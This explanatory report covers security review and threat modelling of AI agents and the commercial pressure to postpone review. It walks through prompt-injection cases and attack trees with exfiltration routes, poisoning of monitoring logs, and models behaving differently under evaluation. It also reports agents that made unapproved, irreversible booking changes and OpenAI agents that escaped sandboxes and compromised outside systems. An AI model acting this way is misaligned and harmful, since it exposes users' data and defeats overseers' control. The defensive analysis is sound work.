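# Security review and threat modelling before AI agents are deployed, and the commercial pressure to postpone them

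## What is a security review of an AI agent, and what can be delayed?

In a security review, security staff decide whether a system may go into use, and under what conditions. They work out how an attacker could misuse the system or how it could go wrong on its own, then decide what access it gets. Companies did this for ordinary software long before they had AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading mail, changing a database or running code. Reviewing one takes time, often in the weeks just before a planned launch. A company in a hurry can shorten the review, narrow it, or leave some of it until customers are using the product.

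Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads the support inbox, looks up the customer's account, and issues a refund when the complaint seems justified. Its core is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent turns that text into action. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the other parts in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): a memory, written instructions that set the agent's role, tools that reach other systems, and the controls and logs used to oversee the agent.

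IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how freely the agent can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how often a human steps in. Much of a security review consists of deciding how much of each to allow. The retailer's agent, for example, could have the payment system in its action-space but little autonomy if a clerk approves every refund.

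### Why an agent is harder to review than ordinary software

The refund agent reads a support inbox that anyone can write to, so a complaint about a broken kettle can include a line telling the agent to refund ten other orders to a new card. If the agent obeys, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a piece for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the term dates from 2022 and that the attack works because models enforce no security boundary between the developer's instructions and untrusted content.

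The comparison in his title is with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that this remedy does not carry over to language models because a model receives trusted and untrusted material as a single stream of tokens (fragments of text) and processes it all together. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to distinguish instructions from data. This is unproven, but the record so far fits it. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, cite a 50% success rate for attackers who adapted their text to beat eight different defences.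 They also describe EchoLeak, a weakness found in Microsoft Copilot in mid-2025 that let a malicious email make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, British government experts think that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact. A reviewer who tries to certify that the refund agent can resist every malicious email will therefore probably never finish. The review has a chance of finishing if the reviewer instead assumes that some emails will succeed and works out how much damage they can do.

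The damage depends on the agent's credentials, the keys and passwords that let it into the customer database and the payment system. Anyone who can steer the agent can use them too. The rule of least privilege therefore limits a person or program to the access its task needs. The refund agent, for example, might see only the account that the email concerns, refund only the card that paid, and need human approval for refunds above £50. The payment system can enforce all of these limits even if the model is easily manipulated. IMDA likewise prefers access controls that block a tool outright to a prompt instruction not to use it.

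*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical case that resembles the retailer's. An organisation adds another supplier's scheduling component to its support agent without thoroughly checking the component's privileges. The agent checks permissions at start-up, then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over the scheduling component can use the agent to reach account-management functions, and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

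Real permission lists also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that began with instructions hidden in a code file. The agent read secret keys from the developer's machine and sent them out in the address lookup made by "ping", a harmless-looking network command. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but had mistakenly allowed ping without it. At least six of the eleven real attacks in the paper involved a breach of least privilege.

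Least privilege has a limit. The refund agent's job, for example, is to pay money to people who write in, so no reviewer can take that power away and still have the product. The ceiling only caps the loss on each refund, and somebody has to decide what loss is tolerable.

An agent also chooses its own steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can agree to them at installation. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task may shift halfway through, so nobody can list every permission it will need beforehand. An agent can therefore cause problems even without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead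 than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, responds to this with a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. The freedom to choose steps also makes a clean test result weaker evidence than it would be for a payroll program, though still useful. The same complaint can lead to different actions on different runs, so IMDA advises running tests many times and with small variations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that some models change their behaviour during evaluation.

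An agent may change after it passes review, because the model's supplier releases a new version, somebody rewrites the prompt, or another team connects a tool. IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes trigger a fresh review, with a light check for a reworded prompt and a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy. The Australian guidance illustrates the risk of not reviewing again with a scenario in which an organisation examines a procurement agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

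Some security work therefore belongs after launch on any schedule. A retailer that plans to re-test whenever the model changes is not postponing anything.

### One release, from proposal to production

The head of customer service proposes the refund agent because the support queue is long. At this stage the review is mostly about whether an agent suits the job at all. IMDA's factors include the sensitivity of the data, whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether anyone can reverse its mistakes. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, went through something similar before it let an agent handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on the severity of an error, on reversibility, and on whether a human could realistically check each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went to the agent, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% needed an engineer's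 approval before the agent acted. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software. (Companies contributed these cases to IMDA themselves, so they show the process as a firm likes to describe it.)

Security staff then build a threat model, a structured account of what could be harmed, by whom, by what route, how likely that is, and what would prevent it. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency and a partner in the Australian guidance, includes threat modelling among its main recommendations for agents. The next step is to test the agent. When the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent for the property company City Developments, it used seven user accounts across four areas of the business. The testers logged in as people with restricted access and steered the conversation towards forbidden subjects over several turns. For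 instance, a user from the property side asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. This work is slow, and the retailer would need to do similar tests with hostile emails.

The next stage is a pilot, in which the agent is put to real use on a small scale. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 for its own employees only, on less critical systems, and without connections to external tool servers. During the pilot, it built the central logging and tested the safeguards that a wider release would need. It began extending the agents to developers in other agencies only after that, with outside contractors to follow. In the retailer's case, production would start when the agent answers the whole inbox.

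The people involved want different things. The head of customer service, the product team and probably the executives who set the goals want the launch. The security team, led by the chief information security officer (CISO), does the review. Whether that team can block a launch varies from firm to firm. At PwC Singapore, which built an agent to draft internal reports, a technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls. The "use case owner", who confirms that the agent serves a business need, remains accountable for its responsible use. IMDA's account of this arrangement doesn't mention a veto for the risk team.

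Residual risk is the risk that remains after a review, even a good one. IMDA says there will always be some, and that the organisation must judge whether it is tolerable. A risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to go ahead despite a known residual risk. IMDA does not specify who that person should be. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should define risk ownership in their policies, so the choice is again left to them. The choice matters because a head of customer service who signs is judging the risk of a launch they gain from, while a CISO who signs takes the blame for a bad outcome despite having little to gain from the launch date.

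### When launch day arrives first

Suppose the retailer has announced the agent for 1 March, and by late February nobody has tested it against hostile emails. The company can delay the launch to April and finish the tests first. Customers then wait in the old queue for another month, and the agent handles no money until it launches.

The company can also postpone the review by keeping the launch date, giving the agent its full powers, and running the tests in April, when the inbox is already live. The retailer then depends for a month on controls that nobody has tried to break. Without a risk acceptance, which records that someone looked at this risk and agreed to it, the company takes the risk without anyone in particular having decided to.

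A reduced-scope launch also keeps the planned date, but the agent starts with less data access, fewer tools or less autonomy than planned. For example, it might read complaints and draft replies while a clerk issues the refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similarly gradual approach, in which access and autonomy grow with experience. This is often a good compromise, but it can fail in two ways. First, a clerk who approves four hundred refunds a day may stop reading them, which is why IMDA suggests tracking how often humans overrule the agent. A rate near zero may mean they are approving its actions without checking them. Second, the scope may be widened before the tests are done. If the product team switches on automatic refunds in mid-March because the pilot "went fine", it has in effect postponed the review.

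The word "delay" covers several of these situations, and surveys often mix them. A manager who reports a "security-related delay" may mean that the launch waited for the review, or that the review was postponed until after the launch. A survey that adds these answers together can count companies that were cautious with companies that were not. A reduced-scope launch fits neither answer well, because the agent launches on time but half of its functions come later. A company that planned six weeks of review from the start will truthfully report no delay, as will a company that skipped the review.

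### Companies that sell agents and companies that use them

If the retailer buys its agent instead of building it, two companies are involved, and each has a launch date and a review that it may or may not finish by then. The Australian guidance addresses developers, vendors and operators of agents separately. IMDA distinguishes the system provider, which builds the agent, from the deployer, which puts it into use, though one firm can be both.

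A company that sells an agent has different incentives from one that deploys an agent for its own staff. The seller earns revenue from the release and may have promised the date in public. A flaw in its product reaches every customer at once, and those customers bear much of the loss. The internal deployer gains mainly by saving labour, and the data at risk are largely its own. It can also start with twenty employees and no public announcement. Waiting is probably easier for the internal deployer, though a chief executive who has promised savings to the board can make an internal date just as hard to move.

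The retailer falls between the two. It deploys the agent for its own purposes, but the agent deals with the public, and customers' accounts are at risk. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, found that the same technology needed different treatment when outsiders could use it. Its internal agents have access to as much company information as possible. For its first agent open to outsiders, the company supplied selected data and had employees check incoming messages before they reached the agent.

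A deployer is also exposed to risks from security work its supplier left undone, and often cannot see what is missing. IMDA advises deployers to demand disclosures about what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to narrow the agent's use where the supplier's security features fall short. The drug company MSD limits use by default, allowing agents that come inside a vendor's software to act only within that vendor's own system. If the seller of the refund agent postponed its tests against hostile emails, the retailer can finish its own review on time and still deploy the agent before those tests are done.

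## How is a threat model of an AI agent made?

Before anyone can test the retailer's agent against hostile emails, someone has to work out what harm those emails could cause. A threat model does this for every way harm could occur. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) takes four questions for threat modelling from an earlier manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

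*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) answers these questions for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its method adapts a risk assessment guide from NIST, the American standards agency. The paper includes its scales and many of its ratings, so a reader can redo most of the calculations. The business in the example is fictional, but the agent's features and default settings come from OpenClaw.

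### Drawing the system

In the example, a solo developer sells an online booking platform to other businesses. The developer gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and an email plugin lets the agent read and answer customers' support messages. The agent can also browse the web, edit files, send messages, keep a long-term memory and run commands on the developer's computer. It uses these commands to query the company's live database, which the booking website, payment program and reporting dashboard also depend on. The agent's working folder contains the product's source code and a file with the database password.

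The analyst turns this description into a data flow diagram, with shapes for programs, data stores and outside parties, and arrows for the data moving between them. The diagram also marks trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different amounts of trust. A support email crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the agent, and so does a web page the agent opens.

Drawing the system shows details that a verbal description can hide. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, a sealed container that the developer can cut off from the network. When the developer turns the sandbox on, the tools that run commands and edit files work inside it, but the browser and the messaging tool stay outside. An analyst who drew the agent as a single box would miss this and overestimate how much the sandbox protects.

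### Assets, harms and adversaries

Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets: the keys to outside services, the messaging accounts, the working folder, the agent's memory and conversation history, the agent application itself, the database, and the platform's users. The list includes users because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controls the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords.

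For each asset, the analyst asks the business what would happen if it lost confidentiality (the wrong person reads it), integrity (somebody or something alters it) or availability (nobody can use it). The answers go on a three-grade scale:

- **Low:** disruption, financial loss or reputational harm is limited, and recovery is straightforward.
- **Moderate:** the damage is noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
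- **High:** the business suffers major disruption, or significant financial or reputational harm, and recovery is slow or perhaps impossible.

Van hamme and colleagues drop the combinations that don't apply and condense the remaining eighteen ratings into nine harmful outcomes. Eight of the nine are rated High for impact. That is plausible for an agent with this much access, but the impact scale then hardly helps to rank the outcomes. The ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood, which is harder to judge.

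The analyst also needs a list of adversaries. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five: an outsider who writes to the agent, someone who controls content the agent will read, someone who tampers with its components, an insider, and an outside service that an attacker has taken over. Van hamme and colleagues include only sources of harm with a credible motive and a way in. For OpenClaw, these are a malicious customer with low skill, a competitor with moderate skill, and an opportunistic outsider with low to moderate skill. They add accidents as a fourth source, because the agent acts without asking for confirmation and its model sometimes makes mistakes.

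The untrusted inputs can be identified from the diagram. They include support emails and their attachments, web pages, and files in the working folder. Telegram is also an untrusted input because outsiders can reach the agent through it.

### Building attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram with a harm at the top and the ways to cause it underneath. Van hamme and colleagues break each harm into objectives, each objective into techniques, and each technique into specific routes through the system. The harm occurs only if every objective is achieved, but one working route is enough to achieve an objective. The analyst takes techniques from published catalogues such as OWASP's and keeps those that the diagram shows are possible.

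In the example that the paper works through most fully, a malicious customer steals other customers' records. The tree, slightly simplified, looks like this:

- **Harm:** customer records leave the company.
  - **Objective 1: steer the model.** The customer sends a support email with an attachment, and hides instructions in it as invisible characters or comments.
  - **Objective 2: get the data out.** Any of these routes will do:
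    - the agent runs a command that uploads the records;
    - the agent emails them;
    - the agent puts them in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, and Telegram sends them out by fetching the image automatically;
    - the agent puts them in a link, which works only if the developer clicks it.

The agent can go through the whole chain in a single turn, without the developer touching anything.

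Two other trees concern damage to the database. In the first, a competitor plants instructions on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that would produce ten billion rows, and the platform would stop working for everyone.

The other tree has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings that old. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment program tries to refund them.

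### Turning the tree into a score

The analyst gives each route two grades. The first, capability fit, compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires. It is High if the attacker is skilled enough, Moderate if the attacker is one grade short, and Low if the attacker is two grades short. The second is the chance that the route succeeds against the controls already in place, which is High if there is no relevant control.

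A lookup table combines the two grades into the route's likelihood. Two Highs, or a High and a Moderate, give High. Two Moderates, or a High and a Low, give Moderate, and every other pair gives Low.

Suppose emailing the records out takes moderate skill, which would fit the published results. The customer has low skill, so capability fit is Moderate. Nothing stops the agent from sending the email, so the chance of success is High. The route's likelihood is therefore High.

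The analyst then works up the tree. An attacker will choose the easiest route, so an objective takes the likelihood of its likeliest route. All the objectives must succeed, so the harm takes the likelihood of its least likely objective. For the theft of records:

likelihood = min(likeliest way to steer the model, likeliest way to get the data out) = min(High, High) = High

Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, with Low counting as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. A result of 1 is Very Low, 2 is Low, 3 or 4 is Moderate, 6 is High and 9 is Very High. The theft is High on both, so its risk is 3 × 3 = 9, or Very High.

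For accidents, an estimate of how often the model makes such a mistake replaces capability fit, and the route's likelihood can't be higher than this estimate. Van hamme and colleagues rate it Moderate for the faulty cancellation. The rating for carrying out the faulty command is High, because the agent can write to the whole database. The route's likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

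These numbers only rank risks. A fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean the expected loss has dropped by two-thirds, because nobody measured a loss or a probability.

### Choosing controls and scoring again

Next the analyst proposes controls and repeats the scoring. Van hamme and colleagues report these results:

| Harm and cause | Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen by a malicious customer | Default settings | High | High | 9 |
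| | Sandbox with no network | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, email allow-list and output filter | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking platform overloaded by a competitor | Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| | Limits on database queries | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted by accident | Default settings | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | Read-only access to the database | Low | High | 3 |

Network sandboxing alone doesn't lower the risk of theft. It stops the agent from uploading records by running a command, but the email tool is outside the container, and Telegram still fetches the image. Either route is enough to keep the second objective at High. The sandbox doesn't reduce the risk of the two database harms either, because the agent has to reach the database to do its job.

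The theft score falls to 3 only when the developer closes the other routes too. An allow-list limits the addresses the agent can email, and a filter strips its replies of web addresses that contain data. The agent still has to read customers' emails as part of its work, so steering the model remains as likely as before and the whole improvement comes from the second objective.

That 3 is rather optimistic. The agent answers customers, and the attacker is a customer, so if the allow-list includes everyone who writes to support, the agent can still email the stolen records to the attacker. The list works only if it is much stricter, for example if the agent drafts replies and the developer sends them. The score also depends on the skill rating. If the analyst decided that an unskilled customer could easily get the data out, capability fit would be High, and the same controls would leave that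 objective at Moderate and the risk at 6.

Least privilege lowers the risk of corrupted records from 6 to 3. With read-only access, the agent can't change a booking no matter what command it writes, but it also can't cancel the unpaid bookings, which is what the developer asked for. Van hamme and colleagues suggest keeping that function and having a person confirm each change before the database saves it. Either way, the developer would also have to move the password file out of the working folder, since an agent that can run commands could otherwise log in with full rights.

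The impact rating in this example is also open to question. The business rated accidental corruption of the database as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High, and MATRA's rule is to use the higher rating for both. With the Moderate rating, the control would still have lowered the score, from 4 to 2, but the starting risk would have looked less urgent.

Finally, the analyst writes down the residual risk. For the theft, it would be useful to state that the risk is Moderate, that hostile emails will probably still steer the model, that the rating depends on both the allow-list and the filter working, and that any new tool able to send data out would void the rating. A manager who signs a risk acceptance with these details understands what they are accepting far better than one who sees only a "3".

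### What STRIDE catches and misses

Many security teams would begin the question "what can go wrong?" with STRIDE, a checklist of six threats that Microsoft developed for ordinary software. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls it a good starting point that needs a lot of additions for agents. Its name comes from the initials of the six categories:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be someone else, as when an outsider poses as the developer on Telegram.
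- **Tampering:** altering data or code, such as the booking records.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action that nobody can prove, for instance because the agent kept no log.
- **Information disclosure:** exposing data to people who shouldn't see it.
- **Denial of service:** making a system unusable, as the ten-billion-row query does.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining rights that one was never given.

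An analyst goes through the diagram and asks which of the six STRIDE categories of threat could apply to each part. In the theft of customer records, the customer writes under their own name, the email arrives unaltered, and the agent uses only permissions it has. STRIDE captures the result as information disclosure. But the cause is that the model treated the customer's text as an instruction, and none of the six categories prompts the analyst to look for that.

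According to the security firm Bishop Fox, STRIDE is hard to apply to AI agents because the analyst must classify each part of the system diagram, and an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. An agent can also be a trusted insider for one process and a possibly hostile outsider for another.

Some researchers broaden the STRIDE categories to cover threats to AI. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering also covers contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege covers jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety restrictions. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) acknowledges that STRIDE doesn't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning, but it uses a list that gives a STRIDE category to each of 38 threats to MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Both can be true, because sorting a known threat into one of six broad categories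 is much easier than using the categories to discover it.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used a newer framework called MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. They then ran an automated STRIDE tool on the same system. The tool found 19 of the threats fully and 13 in part, and missed 16. Two outside annotators concluded that all 16 were genuine and separate threats. The tool found no threats outside the catalogue.

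A third is a large share to miss, but the comparison favours MAESTRO because the researchers had used it to build the catalogue. They also ran the STRIDE tool only once for each of five system designs, and a skilled analyst might have done better than the tool. The tool overlooked more than half of the threats to accountability (four of seven), such as missing records of who approved what, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's categories.

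### What the OWASP lists and MAESTRO add

OWASP's guide describes 17 threats to agents, including poisoning an agent's memory, misusing its tools and exploiting its permissions. An analyst works out which threats apply by answering the guide's questions, such as whether the agent plans its own steps or relies on stored memory. OWASP also publishes a shorter list of the top ten threats, which it announced at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025).

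One entry in the longer list is "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which an attacker exploits the limited attention of the people who approve an agent's actions. The retailer's clerk, who has four hundred refunds a day to approve, is an obvious target. STRIDE has no category that fits this attack well. An analyst might call it denial of service against a person, but the clerk still approves refunds, just without reading them. MAESTRO has no obvious place for it either, because its layers mostly describe technology.

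Huang's MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. From the bottom up, the layers are the underlying model, the data, the software framework, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The evaluation and monitoring layer is especially useful because it makes the analyst treat monitoring as a target. One threat there is poisoned monitoring data, where an attacker feeds false records into the system that monitors the agent to hide an incident from the security team.

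Under STRIDE, an agent changing its own logs would be tampering with one more data store. OWASP's nearest entry is about actions that nobody can trace, mainly because the logs are poor, not about logs that look complete but are false. The OpenClaw example suggests how easily an analyst can miss this threat. Its seven assets include conversation history but no separate monitoring records, though the agent can edit files on the developer's computer. An analyst working through MAESTRO's fifth layer would have to ask where the logs are and whether the agent can change them.

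Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, tested attacks on an agent that monitors a computer network. In one test they tampered with the historical log file that the agent used as its memory, and in another they flooded the agent with replayed traffic. They report that the attacks delayed its updates and increased its computing load. Their threat model had ten classes of threat, and they confirmed two attack cases.

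These lists are still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers instead of seven. OWASP says methods can put newcomers off, so it deliberately doesn't follow any one method in its guide and advises organisations to choose one that suits them. For a small deployment like the booking platform, it is probably enough to draw the diagram, build the trees, and then check for gaps with one of the lists.

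### Treating the model as untrusted

In the OpenClaw example, no control made the model harder to steer, and every reduction in risk came from limits outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalises this, arguing from the record of attackers getting past defences that depend on the model's own judgement. Operating systems have long had a similar problem with untrusted programs, which they handle by checking what each program asks to do. The paper concludes that companies should treat an agent's model the same way, as a component that may request something harmful at any time.

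A reference monitor performs the check. It is software that allows or refuses each action according to a written policy. It must check every action before the action takes effect, and the agent must not be able to bypass or tamper with it. The reference monitor, the policy and the few other parts that must work correctly make up the trusted computing base.

In one example from the shopping protocol, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A second agent should object, but it accepts this because somebody has loosened its instructions. The user trusts the process and approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every digital signature valid. The fixes that Aviv and colleagues propose include a check outside the model that rejects any maximum above the user's limit, however persuasive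 the merchant's text is.

A reviewer following this principle assumes, as with the refund agent, that some attacks will get through. In MATRA's terms, the first objective stays at High and the controls have to lower the second. The reviewer spends more effort on the trusted parts, for instance checking whether the agent can edit its own policy. This part of the review should still hold if the model changes, since it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

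Threat models differ in which parts of an agent they treat as trusted. Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" but counts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as part of the trusted computing base, because an attacker who altered them would undermine the whole system. But this means that every new version of the model changes a trusted part, and the reviewer has to start again.

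*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that better models will not make outside controls unnecessary, because a model's behaviour can still vary between runs and instructions in ordinary language leave room for doubt about what the user authorised. It accepts that models have become harder to manipulate and that outside controls cost money and get in the way of useful work. The argument is convincing for an agent that handles payments or customer records, but it matters less for one that only summarises public web pages.

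A more worrying objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents communicated with one another and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

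According to the paper, the containment was incomplete because the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf. OpenClaw's sandbox has a similar but smaller gap, since an email tool sits outside the container. The paper is right about the cause, but the reviewer then has the hard task of finding every shared service that could carry a message out, including those nobody thought of as part of the agent.

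Somebody also has to write the policy. "Never email more than one customer's record" is easy for software to enforce, while "do not share sensitive data" depends on context the software doesn't have. Restricting access isn't enough either, because all eleven real attacks in the paper involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't, often after the agent had obtained it legitimately. One remedy is to label data by its source and control where data with each label may go. But a model mixes everything it reads, so its output has to carry all the labels. After OpenClaw had read both a customer's email and the booking database, a strict rule could stop it from answering the customer.

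### How much of the result is guesswork

Trained people can agree fairly well on how severe a threat is. Aviv and colleagues scored each threat by averaging two numbers from 0 to 10, one from CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and one for features of agents such as planning and opacity. They then multiplied the average by 0.97 because the attacks had been demonstrated but not observed in real use. Poisoned text that reaches the agent before it authorises a payment scores (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which is in the High band.

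Eight experts scored a sample of 25 threats with the same instructions, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original scorer's. The bands are broad, which makes agreement more likely. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be much lower.

This exercise measured severity but not how likely an attack is. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that MATRA's likelihoods are expert judgements. For example, they relied on their own judgement to rate how often a model forgets the word "unpaid" as Moderate. They keep the scales coarse and record each rating so that others can challenge it. They suggest that results from attack tests or operating logs could improve such estimates.

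The rules for combining likelihoods add their own errors, which can overstate or understate the risk. If two steps must both succeed and each has an independent 50% chance, the true chance is 25%, but taking the lower of the two gives 50%. If an attacker has three independent routes with a 30% chance each, the chance that at least one works is about 66%, but taking the highest gives 30%. Understating the risk is the more dangerous error for an agent with many tools, so Van hamme and colleagues advise looking at all the open routes as well as the easiest.

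Many of the listed threats have also had little testing. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats in 66 studies into 32 families. It also examines 22 studies that attacked agents in experiments and published code, data or other materials. Most of that work concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and misused tools. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents, as did ten of the eleven benchmarks the paper reviews. Only seven of the studies tested a defence.

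Threats to human oversight had less coverage, so an analyst has little evidence for rating the threat of the overloaded clerk. Baek and colleagues stress that their findings describe the studies they selected, and other work may exist. Still, an analyst should probably mark such a threat as untested rather than Low, because the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that the risk is low.

Test results can mislead too, because researchers use "attack success rate" for different things. It may mean that the model wrote a forbidden sentence, that the agent chose a malicious tool, or that data actually left the system. Only the last is the harm at the top of the OpenClaw tree. An analyst who uses the rate of forbidden sentences as the likelihood of data leaving the system may overstate the risk considerably.

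### How long it takes

Van hamme and colleagues don't report the hours they spent on OpenClaw, so for a manager deciding whether to move a launch date, the best available guide to how long this takes is the amount of work. Modelling a single agent for a one-person company required a diagram, eighteen impact ratings, nine harmful outcomes with their trees, and a new score for each set of controls. The payment protocol was much larger. Each expert entered 21 values per threat, so scoring all 48 threats once would take one expert 1,008 entries.

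The work grows with the number of tools, inputs and outside parties. Rating the impact of each harm also requires someone who knows the business, and that person may be busy preparing the launch. Leath and Huang (2026) want to build threat modelling into the software release process. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, they observe that companies already have agents in production without corresponding threat models. A company that has never modelled an agent can estimate the work by taking one harm from the diagram to the second score before it announces a launch date.

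## Why would a company launch before the review is finished?

Once a company knows roughly how long its review will take, it can compare the cost of waiting with the loss that waiting would prevent. Waiting T weeks pays if

s × (p0 − pT) × L > c × T

L is the total loss from a serious incident, and s is the company's share of that loss. The chance of an incident is p0 without the review and pT with it. Each week of waiting costs the company c.

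In an invented example, an agent's failure would cost the company and everyone else a total of $20 million. A six-week review would lower the chance of failure in the first year from 10% to 4%, and each week of waiting would cost the company $150,000. Waiting would therefore cost $900,000 and prevent an expected loss of 0.06 × $20 million = $1.2 million, so a company that bears the whole loss should wait. A company that bears half of it would avoid an expected loss of only $600,000, so it would launch before the review is finished, even though waiting would leave the company and everyone else $300,000 better off overall. The company gains from waiting only if it bears more than 75% of the loss ($900,000 ÷ $1.2 million).

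Some weeks of a review reduce risk more than others, though. Suppose the first two weeks each cut the risk by two percentage points and the other four by half a point each. Waiting two weeks would cost $300,000 and prevent $800,000 of expected loss. Even a company that bears only half the loss (s = 0.5) would avoid $400,000, so it should wait the two weeks. Each later week costs $150,000 and prevents only $100,000 of loss, so even a company that bears the whole loss should launch after two weeks. Shortening a review can therefore be sensible if the reviewers do the most useful work first.

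Postponing the review is even more tempting. If the company launches on time and finishes the review six weeks later, it runs the higher risk for six weeks instead of a year. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the extra expected loss is about $140,000. Waiting would cost $900,000, so the company would do better to postpone the review even if it bore the whole loss.

That calculation assumes that the postponed review ends after six weeks. Waiting would have been cheaper if the review took more than 39 weeks, or if more than three-quarters of the year's extra risk fell in the first six weeks, for instance because attackers rush to try out a new product.

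### The loss that falls on other people

The company's share of the damage, s, is below one whenever customers or strangers bear part of it. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does.

One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A low s can therefore make a review worse as well as shorter, because a team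 that won't bear the losses from its mistakes can easily spend six weeks on the wrong tests.

Software sellers have often borne very little of the loss. *Bad Code*, in The New Republic, reports that American courts have let them use their licences to disclaim almost all liability for defects. If the seller of the refund agent bore a fifth of the $20 million loss, waiting would save it $240,000 and cost it $900,000.

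Some of the victims may have no dealings with the company. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon. A hijacked support agent that emails scams to strangers creates the same problem, because the people who fall for the scam can lose their savings while the company may lose some goodwill.

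### What a week of waiting costs

For an agent that a company uses internally, c is mostly the labour it would have saved. For a product it can be much larger, and Anderson's explanation starts with three features of software markets:

- A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it. Economists call this a network effect.
- The first copy costs a great deal to make and later copies cost almost nothing.
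- Customers find it expensive to switch to another product.

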